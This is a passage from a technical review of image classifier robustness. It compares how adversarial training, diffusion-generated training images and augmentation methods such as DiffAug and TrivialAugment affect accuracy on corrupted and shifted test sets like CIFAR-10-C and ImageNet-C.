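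## Results by type of corruption, and on ImageNet

Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are about equally accurate on noise, blur and most digital effects, but much less accurate on fog and low contrast. Published results do not show whether generated images change this pattern, because almost all the accuracies for individual corruption types come from networks trained without such images. There is even less evidence for ImageNet, because no published study appears to have used corrupted or newly collected pictures to test a network adversarially trained with generated images.

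### Accuracy on each corruption type

*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports CIFAR-10-C results for one architecture trained without generated images at six perturbation limits, from 2/255 to 12/255. The table shows percent accuracy without an adversarial attack. The last column is for the network that Ford and colleagues tested, which was also trained at 8/255.

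| Corruption | Standard | 2/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 8/255, Ford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 28.4 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 72.5 | not listed |
| Shot noise | 38.1 | 87.4 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 82.8 |
| Impulse noise | 48.5 | 74.5 | 75.4 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Defocus blur | 67.3 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 71.5 | 83.5 |
| Glass blur | 34.1 | 79.1 | 77.8 | 69.8 | 80.2 |
| Motion blur | 59.1 | 81.8 | 75.9 | 68.4 | 80.5 |
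| Zoom blur | 58.1 | 85.6 | 79.0 | 70.6 | 82.8 |
| Snow | 62.4 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 70.9 | 82.6 |
| Fog | 72.4 | 74.4 | 59.1 | 52.5 | 72.7 |
| Brightness | 83.1 | 91.8 | 82.1 | 71.7 | 87.1 |
| Contrast | 55.3 | 58.6 | 42.0 | 38.2 | 77.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 67.9 | 86.5 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 81.8 |

With a training limit of 8/255, the first network's accuracy is between 75% and 82% on every type in the table except fog and contrast. Accuracy on those two also falls the most as the limit rises from 2/255 to 8/255. It drops by 15 points for fog and 17 for contrast, compared with 10 for brightness and an average of 3 for the three noise types.

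The standard network in this comparison is weak. It reaches only 83.1% on brightness, compared with 93.3% for the standard network trained by Kireev and colleagues. This weakness probably explains why training at 2/255 seems to help even on fog and contrast, where Kireev and colleagues found losses at every limit they listed. It also exaggerates the 52-point gain on Gaussian noise at 8/255.

The two networks trained at 8/255 differ by less than 7 points on most corruption types, but by 14 points on fog and 35 on contrast. Accuracy on brightened images, which is usually close to clean accuracy, differs by only 5 points, so clean accuracy cannot explain the 35-point gap on contrast. The cause could be differences in architecture, training settings or how the researchers prepared the test images.

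Averages within a group can mislead too. A good average for digital effects need not mean good accuracy at low contrast, because the group also includes pixelation and JPEG compression. The network tested by Ford and colleagues was 85% accurate on both of these, only 2 points below its clean accuracy.

*Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) directly compared released networks on CIFAR-10 images that it blurred using a separate ResNet-50 as the target. The Wide-ResNet-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained on EDM images was 73.4% accurate. Two networks with the same architecture, trained with external photographs instead, scored 69.2% and 68.9%. The EDM network led the weaker of these by 4.5 points on blurred images and 2.8 points on clean ones, but the weaker network dates from 2019 and its training recipe differs in many other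 ways.

The combined scores from OODRobustBench, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, provide very little information about fog and contrast, which together make up one-fifteenth of the score. The network trained on DDPM images has a 0.48-point advantage in effective robustness, which could come entirely from gains of about 7 points above the trend on each of these two types. It could also come from small gains elsewhere that outweigh losses on both.

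### Where clean accuracy is a poor guide

Li and colleagues' trend lines are least reliable for noise, fog, contrast and CIFAR-10-R, as measured by R² (the share of the variation between networks that a line explains).

Accuracy on noisy images is more predictable for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. Under Gaussian noise, R² is 0.84 for adversarially trained networks and close to zero for standard ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which makes all the networks fairly accurate on noisy images and so leaves less room for them to differ. The standard networks described above differ more, with one scoring 28% on Gaussian noise and the one from Kireev and colleagues scoring 47%. The R² values are not fully comparable, because those for standard networks come from *Accuracy on the Line*, which transformed the accuracies before fitting.

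The poor fit for fog and contrast may come from adversarially trained networks' reliance on low frequencies. Two networks can be equally accurate on clear images but differ in how well they detect the faint shapes left in fog.

When Li and colleagues remove the networks with the lowest sum of accuracy and robust accuracy, the fit for the hard-to-predict shifts gets worse, so they conclude that most exceptions to the trend are high-performing networks. They had trained most of the weaker networks themselves with a few similar recipes, while the stronger ones came from many research groups and used a wider range of losses, augmentations and extra data. Architecture seems to matter less, since their own networks covered 20 architectures and still followed the trend.

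Part of this decline would occur even if strong networks were no more erratic than weak ones. If b is the slope of the line, v the standard deviation of clean accuracy across networks and σ the typical distance from the line, then

$$R^2=\frac{b^2v^2}{b^2v^2+\sigma^2}$$

Removing weak networks narrows the range of clean accuracy and so reduces v. Suppose b is 1 and v falls from 6 points to 3. For a predictable shift with σ = 1, R² falls only from 0.97 to 0.90. For an erratic one with σ = 3, it falls from 0.80 to 0.50. The difference in R² between the two kinds of shift therefore grows, although no network has moved away from its line. The evidence that the exceptions are strong networks is more direct for noise, where every collapse that Li and colleagues observed was in a publicly released network.

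This matters for generated images because most networks trained on them are among the strong, varied ones. On fog or contrast, one of these networks could lie several points from the line for reasons unrelated to its training images.

### Newly collected photographs and renditions

Clean accuracy predicts accuracy on newly collected photographs much better. CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC are not among the poorly predicted shifts, so networks trained on generated images probably gain about as much on them as their clean accuracy suggests. This is an inference from the trend across networks, because Li and colleagues plot the accuracies for each test set but do not tabulate each network's score.

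Small test sets also make differences in accuracy harder to measure precisely. CIFAR-10.1 has 2,000 images, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. For CINIC, Li and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 images, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points at the same accuracy.

The artistic renditions in CIFAR-10-R are harder to classify. They keep an object's general shape but change its colours and textures, and clean accuracy is a weaker predictor of a network's accuracy on them.

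### Robust accuracy and the collapse under noise

The corruption types rank similarly under attack. The next table gives the average drop in robust accuracy, in points, when Li and colleagues attacked shifted images instead of the original CIFAR-10 test images. All the networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255.

| Shift | Average fall in robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shot noise | 8 |
| Gaussian noise | 9 |
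| Impulse noise | 12 |
| Fog | 30 |
| Contrast | 32 |
| CIFAR-10-R | 38 |
| All shifts, combined score | 18 |

The average falls under noise are small, but the Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained on generated images with helper-based adversarial training is an exception. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli designed this method to keep training from pushing decision boundaries unnecessarily far from the images, because this lowers clean accuracy. The network's robust accuracy is 60.9% on the original images, but it falls by 43 points under impulse noise, 46 under Gaussian noise and 38 under shot noise. Under Gaussian noise, the network therefore misclassifies about 85% of the images when attacked.

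The collapse is large enough to explain the network's poor combined score for robust accuracy. The network scores 35.1% on shifted images, 3.1 points below the 38.2% predicted by the trend line. On the three noise types, it loses 31, 37 and 30 points more than the average network. Each type counts for one-thirtieth of the score, so together these extra losses lower the score by 3.3 points. Among all the networks, this one ranks 22nd for robust accuracy on the original images and 57th on the combination of shifted images and new kinds of attack.

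Without an attacker, the network is 88.1% accurate on clean images and 69.4% on shifted ones, about 0.8 points below the trend line for ordinary accuracy. An accuracy test on CIFAR-10-C would therefore give little warning of the collapse under attack. If noise caused the whole shortfall, accuracy on the three noise types would average about 8 points below the trend.

The generated images alone do not explain this failure, because none of the three other helper-based networks on RobustBench collapses, including the ResNet-18 that also used generated images. Gowal and colleagues' network, trained on DDPM images, lies 0.7 points above the trend for robust accuracy on shifted images. A collapse of the same size would have lowered its score by about 3 points, so it very probably did not collapse. The larger EDM network lies 0.8 points below the trend, so it may be mildly weak under noise, but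 a comparable collapse is unlikely.

Such collapses occur more consistently with some other training choices. Li and colleagues found them in every network trained with AutoAugment or IDBH, two methods that apply varied transformations to training images, but not with the other augmentations they tested. They suspect the cause is a transformation that only those two methods use. A recipe for training vision transformers also led to collapses under Gaussian and shot noise, but it combines so many techniques that the cause can't be identified.

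Results with AutoAugment also show why accuracy and robust accuracy need separate measurements. In a comparison of Wide-ResNet-34-10 networks, replacing random cropping with AutoAugment raised effective robustness for ordinary accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered it for robust accuracy by 1.3 points.

### ImageNet

Huang and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with and without four million generated images, but they tested these networks only on clean images and under AutoAttack, so the comparison doesn't cover corruptions. They describe their experiments as focused on standard ℓ∞ robustness. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) reports ImageNet-C results for networks trained on generated images, but those networks had no adversarial training.

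Swin-L, a large vision transformer trained without generated images, is the most robust ImageNet network in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Its accuracy falls from 78.92% on clean images to 45.84% on shifted ones, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 falls from 59.82% to 23.59%. The shifted score combines results on the 15 corruption types and four other test sets of very different difficulty.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, trained that Swin-L and reported results for each test set separately. They also compared standard and adversarial training on the same architectures, with a limit of 4/255. The table gives percent accuracy with no attacker, for standard and then adversarial training. The last row gives 100 minus the mean corruption error instead of accuracy, and higher is still better.

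| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original | 75.9 → 66.1 | 75.8 → 73.4 | 83.4 → 76.8 | 84.3 → 78.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 63.3 → 53.0 | 61.6 → 60.4 | 72.3 → 64.5 | 74.2 → 66.2 |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and viewpoints) | 17.9 → 9.1 | 13.2 → 12.7 | 25.5 → 15.5 | 27.1 → 17.7 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be difficult) | 0.1 → 2.6 | 11.4 → 8.9 | 35.8 → 13.1 | 41.3 → 14.1 |
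| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 35.4 → 40.3 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 46.6 → 53.5 | 53.5 → 59.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 → 21.8 | 23.7 → 35.7 | 32.4 → 39.3 | 40.1 → 45.1 |
| ImageNet-C (100 − mCE) | 23.3 → 15.3 | 34.3 → 36.6 | 45.6 → 39.3 | 55.4 → 40.7 |

Adversarial training lowers the ImageNet-C score for three of the four architectures. ConvNeXt-L loses 14.7 points, more than twice its loss in clean accuracy. ViT-B gains 2.3 points, but over a weak standard version, because the architecture needs a lot of training data. Liu and colleagues also tested a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million photographs, which had a clean accuracy of 84.6% and an ImageNet-C score of 57.5. They suggest that attacked images add variety to the training data for the version without pretraining.

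The kind of attack used in training also matters. Rusak and colleagues found that universal adversarial training, which uses one shared perturbation for many images, slightly raised an AlexNet's average accuracy on ImageNet-C but severely reduced its accuracy on some corruption types.

Accuracy on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R rises by 5 to 18 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a greater reliance on shape. They removed high frequencies from test images and measured how much of the frequency range each network needed to classify them correctly. Adversarially trained networks needed less of the high-frequency detail that carries texture, and artists often change texture. But accuracy on ObjectNet, which tests new viewpoints and unusual objects, falls for every architecture in the table.

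ResNet-50 shows a small gain on ImageNet-A because the photographs in that set were chosen for being misclassified by standard ResNet-50 networks, so the standard network's accuracy starts at almost zero. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-B, which the selection targeted less directly, lose 27 and 23 points.

The benchmark by Li and colleagues also allows a rough prediction for the networks trained by Huang and colleagues. The published effective robustness values imply these trend lines for ImageNet, with all quantities in percent:

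$$\text{shifted accuracy}\approx 1.02\times\text{clean accuracy}-36.1$$

$$\text{shifted robust accuracy}\approx 0.49\times\text{robust accuracy}-5.8$$

Generated images raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points for ConvNeXt-B and 0.9 points for ViT-B/16. If the networks follow the trend, their accuracy on shifted images should rise by about the same amounts, and their robust accuracy on those images should rise by about 2.4 and 1.6 points, half as much as on the original images. The gain in robust accuracy would probably be much smaller on foggy images, since Li and colleagues found that 10 more points of robust accuracy on clean ImageNet images bring only about one point on foggy ones.

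Pretraining can affect performance on shifted images much more than these predicted gains, so a test of those gains would need to compare networks with the same starting weights. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the standard ConvNeXt-L's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 41.3% to 59.8% and its ImageNet-C score from 55.4 to 63.7.

Fog and reduced contrast would be especially useful corruptions to test on networks aligned with a diffusion model's internal features. When Huang and colleagues added this alignment to training with generated images, the network's output became less sensitive to small input changes, most of all at low frequencies. This lower sensitivity might help with fog and reduced contrast, or it might make the network worse at detecting the faint shapes that remain.

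## Generated images without adversarial training

Standard training gains much less from generated images than adversarial training does. In the closest available control, a million EDM images raised a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 1.2 points on both clean and corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, newly generated images have made almost no difference. Augmentations designed for corruptions often add more than 10 points without any generated images.

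### Typical images and better selection

Generated images can raise clean accuracy considerably in standard training. In *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) added images from EDM2, a successor to EDM, to the ImageNet training set. With three million randomly chosen images, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.5% for a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch and from 69.3% to 72.1% for a ResNet-50.

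They also found that generators produce too many typical images of each class. To show this, they looked up each real image's nearest neighbour within its class, using features from a pretrained network. They put images that were the nearest neighbour of at least one other image in a "homogeneous" half and the rest in a "heterogeneous" half. Generated images resembled the homogeneous half more closely, and classifiers were more accurate on that half.

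Their selection method corrects for this. Let g be the features of a generated image, r those of a real one, and a those of an anchor that represents the typical look of the class. The score is

$$S=(1-\alpha)\cos(g,r)-\alpha\cos(a-r,\;g-r)$$

The first term rewards generated images that resemble the real image, and the second rewards those that differ from it in the direction away from the anchor. The anchor for a homogeneous image is the centre of the homogeneous images in its class, and for a heterogeneous image it is the closest homogeneous image.

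With α = 0.5 and three million selected images, the ViT-B/16 reached 74.0% and the ResNet-50 73.3%, 0.5 and 1.2 points more than with random selection. Selecting the images that CLIP, an image-and-text model, rated as best matching their class name did worse than random selection (70.9% and 71.0%). Liu, Liang and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's tendency to score typical images higher. Confidence filters in adversarial training could have the same weakness.

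The curated sets also did best on Tiny-ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C, but the paper shows those results only in charts. The results compare ways of selecting images, so they provide little evidence of how much generated images improve accuracy on corrupted images.

### The control on CIFAR-10-C

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, provide that comparison. They trained a Wide-ResNet-28-4 in the standard way, with and without the million EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. Each epoch had the same number of images in both cases, so generated images replaced some of the repeated views of real ones. Besides the usual 15 corruption types, they tested the networks on a second benchmark with corruptions chosen to be unlike those 15. Accuracies are in percent:

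| Dataset | Clean, without → with | Usual corruptions, without → with | Other corruptions, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.61 → 95.81 | 71.55 → 72.76 | 70.50 → 74.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.43 → 80.26 | 48.11 → 51.09 | 46.66 → 49.95 |
| TinyImageNet | 61.95 → 73.37 | 24.67 → 33.43 | 31.03 → 39.88 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was 23.1 points both with and without generated images. Adding them reduced the error rate by about a fifth on clean images but by only 4% on corrupted ones. The gap also barely changed on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose by 2.8 points on clean images and 3.0 on corrupted ones.

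On the second benchmark, however, which uses other corruptions, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose by 4.3 points, more than three times the gain on clean images. Testing only on the usual 15 corruption types may therefore understate how much generated images improve robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. But each result is the best of three runs, so differences of about a point could be partly due to chance.

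The gains on TinyImageNet are much larger, but the generator was trained on ImageNet, and therefore on many additional photographs. Even so, accuracy rose by only 8.8 points on corrupted images, compared with 11.4 on clean ones, so the gap between them widened.

The gains also depend somewhat on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, generated images raised a ResNeXt's accuracy by 3.7 points on clean images and 5.9 points on corrupted ones. For a DenseNet, the gains were 3.2 and 3.5 points.

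All these gains are small compared with those from ordinary augmentation. TrivialAugment, which applies random changes to images, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 71.55% to 87.10% without any generated images. It also raised clean accuracy to 96.83%, a point higher than with generated images.

### Adding painted textures

Siedel and colleagues then changed the style of the generated images. They suspected that diffusion images have realistic shapes but slightly wrong textures, and that replacing the textures would make a classifier rely on the shapes. Their method uses a pretrained network to turn an image and a painting into feature maps, x and s. It then rescales each of the image's maps to have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the painting's:

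$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(s)$$

A second network turns the result back into a picture. A frog, for example, keeps its outline but takes on the colours and brushwork of the painting. The paintings come from a set of 1,000, and the strength of the effect on generated images varies at random.

Experiments on CIFAR-100 isolate each method's contribution. The corrupted accuracies here differ slightly from those above because they cover all the benchmark's corruption types, including the four extra ones.

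| Augmentation | Clean, without → with generated images (%) | Corrupted, without → with generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.43 → 80.26 | 48.84 → 51.96 |
| Stylization | 78.94 → 81.25 | 62.27 → 63.69 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.85 → 82.27 | 65.87 → 67.10 |
| Both | 82.09 → 82.40 | 70.10 → 71.56 |

Stylization and TrivialAugment account for most of the improvement. When either is used, generated images add only 1.2 to 1.5 points of corrupted accuracy, although this can be more than they add to clean accuracy.

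On CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment with added noise and random erasing of image patches, but without generated images, reached 91.71% accuracy on the 15 corruption types. Adding stylization and generated images raised accuracy to 92.41%, and training for 600 epochs raised it to 93.54%. NoisyMix, the strongest earlier method, reached 92.80% after 600 epochs.

FID was also a poor predictor of how useful the stylized images were for training. Stylizing every generated CIFAR-10 image worsened the FID from 2.5 to 52. On CIFAR-100, networks did best when 40% to 50% of the generated images were stylized, even though this worsened the FID from 3.3 to between 9.6 and 13.1.

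Two details limit the comparison with earlier work. The network that computes the feature maps was pretrained on ImageNet, so the method uses external data. The generator had also trained on the images that Siedel and colleagues held out for tuning, and they say this probably led them to choose too high a share of generated images.

### Training on generated images alone

Networks trained without any real images do far worse on corruptions. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* tested several such networks, trained on images from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. Their accuracy on corrupted images is an average over ten corruption types, five from ImageNet-C and five from a related benchmark that uses scene depth to simulate effects such as fog and poor focus.

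| Network | Real images: clean / corrupted (%) | Generated images: clean / corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 / 53.0 | 42.9 / 14.4 |
| ViT-B | 76.8 / 53.6 | 51.0 / 25.4 |
| CLIP | 68.3 / 45.6 | 55.1 / 23.5 |

Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the loss. The ResNet-50 trained on real images keeps 66% of its clean accuracy under corruption, while the one trained on generated images keeps 34%. The two models' training recipes also differ, so the source of the images may not explain the whole difference.

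SynCLR is a clearer test because its clean accuracy is high. This network learned its features from 600 million generated images, and only its final layer was fitted to real ones. It is 80.5% accurate on clean ImageNet images, compared with 76.7% for MoCo v3, which learned its features from real photographs. On corrupted images, SynCLR is 4.4 points less accurate than MoCo v3.

The loss occurs only on some types of corruption. On shot noise, motion blur, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression, SynCLR averages 40.4% and MoCo v3 50.4%. On the five depth-based corruptions, which include fog, SynCLR is about a point ahead. The paper suggests that real photographs already contain some noise and blur, while generated ones lack them. This explanation fits the losses on noise and compression, but the experiments do not test it directly. It also fits the theory of Odunlami and colleagues, in which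 training on generated images does not constrain how a classifier behaves on real images that the generator never produces.

Mixing real images with generated ones prevents the loss of corruption robustness. CLIP trained on 371 million images kept 52% of its clean accuracy under corruption when the images were all real, 31% when they were all generated, and 52% when they were a mix of both. Adversarial training on generated images usually includes 20% to 30% real images in each batch, which may prevent the same loss.

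The text prompts also affect robustness. A ViT-B trained on 16 million images kept 42% of its clean accuracy when the prompts were only class names, and 54% when varied phrases such as "high-quality photo of" came before the names.

### DiffAug: noising and denoising real images

A diffusion model can also alter existing training images. Sastry, Dumpala and Oore (2024), in *DiffAug*, add a random amount of noise to a real image and then remove it in a single step:

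$$x_t=\mu(x_0,t)+\sigma(t)\,\epsilon,\qquad \hat x_t=x_t+\sigma^2(t)\,s_\phi(x_t,t)$$

Here x₀ is the training image, possibly rescaled by μ, and ε is Gaussian noise. The time t is random, with more noise at later times. The diffusion network s_φ estimates the direction in which the noisy image becomes more probable. With a perfect network, the result x̂_t is the average of all images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability.

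With little noise, few images could have produced x_t, so their average looks almost like the original. Adding more noise increases the number of possible images, and their average becomes a blurry picture that may no longer show the right object, as in one example where a dog comes to resemble a building. The classifier trains on both the original and the averaged image with the original label, adding the two losses.

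Wrong labels do less harm here than one might expect because they occur mainly on badly degraded images, and the classifier can learn to be less confident on those. Full sampling would produce sharp images with wrong labels, so the classifier could not use image quality to tell when to be less confident.

Sampling a new image starts from pure noise, takes tens or hundreds of steps, and is meant to produce what looks like a clean photograph. DiffAug starts from a real photograph, takes one step, and deliberately keeps the flaws in the result. It is in effect a corruption augmentation that uses a diffusion model, and it is fast enough to run during training.

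The main experiments used a diffusion model trained only on ImageNet. The next table gives accuracy in percent without and with DiffAug. The corrupted images are at the highest of five severity levels, so accuracy on them is much lower than an average over all five levels would be.

| Training | Clean | All 15 types | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.2 → 76.0 | 17.9 → 20.9 | 22.2 → 23.0 | 4.2 → 4.2 |
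| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5 → 77.3 | 26.7 → 29.5 | 22.9 → 28.8 | 13.1 → 15.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 76.7 → 76.5 | 31.9 → 33.8 | 32.0 → 37.3 | 9.6 → 15.0 |
| ResNet-50, both | 75.8 → 75.7 | 39.5 → 41.2 | 38.8 → 41.2 | 25.6 → 31.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 83.7 → 83.6 | 50.8 → 52.8 | 69.2 → 70.2 | 56.8 → 57.0 |

AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of an image. DeepAugment distorts images by interfering with the internal signals of an image-processing network. In every comparison, DiffAug raises accuracy on corrupted images by 2 to 3 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by at most 0.2 points. Ten more epochs of AugMix alone added only 0.4 points, so extra training does not explain the gain.

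DiffAug improves the standard ResNet-50 mostly on blur (by 6.8 points on average) and noise (by 4.0 points). Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also helps most with these corruptions, but it causes large losses on fog and contrast that DiffAug avoids. When combined with AugMix or DeepAugment, DiffAug also raises accuracy on fog and contrast by 2 to 6 points.

Sastry and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with 50,000 added images, newly generated by diffusion models trained only on ImageNet, using four combinations of model and sampling method. Accuracy on the most severe corruptions stayed between 17.8% and 18.0%, compared with 17.9% before. This is a weak test because 50,000 images add only about 4% to ImageNet's training set.

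A larger set of 1.3 million images from Stable Diffusion did no better on the most severe corruptions, where accuracy was 17.6%, but it raised accuracy on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R from 36.2% to 49.3%. The added images evidently helped the network recognize drawings and paintings, which were in Stable Diffusion's own training data, but did not help it handle noise or fog. Adding DiffAug to this training raised accuracy on the most severe corruptions to 20.2%.

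The paper's largest gains also depend on averaging the classifier's predictions over several noised and denoised copies of each test image, which raises the DiffAug-trained ResNet-50 from 20.9% to 32.2%. These results are not comparable with those of networks that classify each test image only once.

### Methods built for corruptions

Targeted augmentation had outperformed additional data on corrupted images well before these studies. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found that combining AugMix and DeepAugment gave higher accuracy on ImageNet-C than training on 1,000 times as much labelled data. Every method in that study that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blurry photographs, so the gains were not limited to simulated corruptions.

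On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested two leading methods from the RobustBench corruption ranking. CARD-Deck is an ensemble of compressed networks. PLAT, by Kireev and colleagues, is a mild form of adversarial training that limits how different the changed image looks, as measured by another network, instead of how much its pixel values change. The table compares them with two networks trained at 8/255. Shifted accuracy again combines results on corrupted images and four other test sets.

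| Network | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Effective robustness (points) | Robust (%) | Robust, shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | +5.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| PLAT, ResNet-18 | 94.7 | 80.3 | +4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 83.4 | 64.6 | −1.1 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Adversarial training with EDM images, Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 93.2 | 76.0 | about +1.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |

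PLAT is 4.3 points more accurate than the EDM network on shifted images, despite using a much smaller architecture, and CARD-Deck is 7.5 points more accurate. Both also do better on these images than expected from their clean accuracy. Neither resists attacks at 8/255, so they do not replace adversarial training where an attacker is a concern. But they show that today's adversarially trained networks are well below the accuracy possible on shifted images.

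### Filling in the four-model comparison

The closest CIFAR-10-C results for the four models come from two different architectures:

| Training | Generated images | Network | Clean (%) | CIFAR-10-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 94.61 | 71.55 |
| Standard | 1 million EDM | Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 95.81 | 72.76 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | None | Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 85.29 | 76.37 |
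| Adversarial, 8/255 | 50 million EDM | Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | not listed; roughly 84 to 85 |

The last figure is the estimate based on how external photographs affected similar networks. Using this estimate, generated images add about 8 points to adversarial training and 1.2 to standard training, so the corruption penalty falls by roughly 7 points.

Even without the estimate, it is almost certain that generated images improved accuracy on corrupted images more in adversarial training than in standard training. The EDM network's combined score is 9.0 points higher than that of the network without extra images. Because that score averages CIFAR-10-C with the other four test sets, the gains on the two parts must add up to about 18 points. If CIFAR-10-C accuracy had risen by only 1.2 points, as in standard training, accuracy on the other sets would have had to rise by almost 17, which is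 very unlikely because clean accuracy rose by only 8.

Most of this difference reflects clean accuracy. The same subtraction on clean images gives 1.2 − 8.0 = −6.8 points, nearly the same as the estimated change on corrupted images.

The average penalty in this table is also negative without generated images, at −4.8 points, because adversarial training already beats plain standard training on CIFAR-10-C. Generated images would widen that lead. The result reverses if the standard network uses strong augmentation, which gives it 91.71% without generated images, about 7 points above the estimate for the adversarially trained EDM network.

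Adversarial training does worsen performance on fog and contrast, but neither result with generated images can be compared on these corruptions. Siedel and colleagues publish only averages over corruption types, and no results by type are listed for the adversarially trained EDM network.

For ImageNet-C, Sastry and colleagues report results for standard training with and without generated images, but only at the highest severity, and they used the generated images only in ten epochs of fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained networks that could complete the comparison, but these have no corruption results. For Tiny-ImageNet-C, Siedel and colleagues report both results for standard training, but both results for adversarial training are missing. None of these studies trained all four models with the same architecture and schedule.

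### Combining the methods within adversarial training

None of the studies above measures accuracy on corrupted images after combining generated images, corruption augmentation and adversarial training. Wang and colleagues came closest when they tried CutMix and four other augmentation methods without success, but they measured only clean and robust accuracy.

Related attempts without generated images have had mixed results. Rusak and colleagues combined stylized images with noise that a second network learned to make as harmful as possible. Their method targets corruptions and does not tailor a small change to each image, as an attacker would. Li and colleagues tested MSD+REx, which trains against several kinds of attack and treats each as a separate domain that the network must handle equally well. On a ResNet-18, MSD+REx scored lower on shifted images than ordinary adversarial training,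 in both accuracy (59.9% versus 64.6%) and robust accuracy (26.2% versus 30.2%).

TrivialAugment is a more promising candidate. It raised effective robustness in adversarial training, and in standard training, adding generated images to it still slightly improved accuracy on corrupted images. AutoAugment is riskier because it collapsed under noise, so any such combination needs testing on corrupted images both with and without an attacker. DiffAug is another option, and Sastry and colleagues propose extending it to adversarial training. It improved results on fog and contrast only when combined with AugMix or DeepAugment, so an experiment aimed at those corruptions would probably need at least one of those methods.
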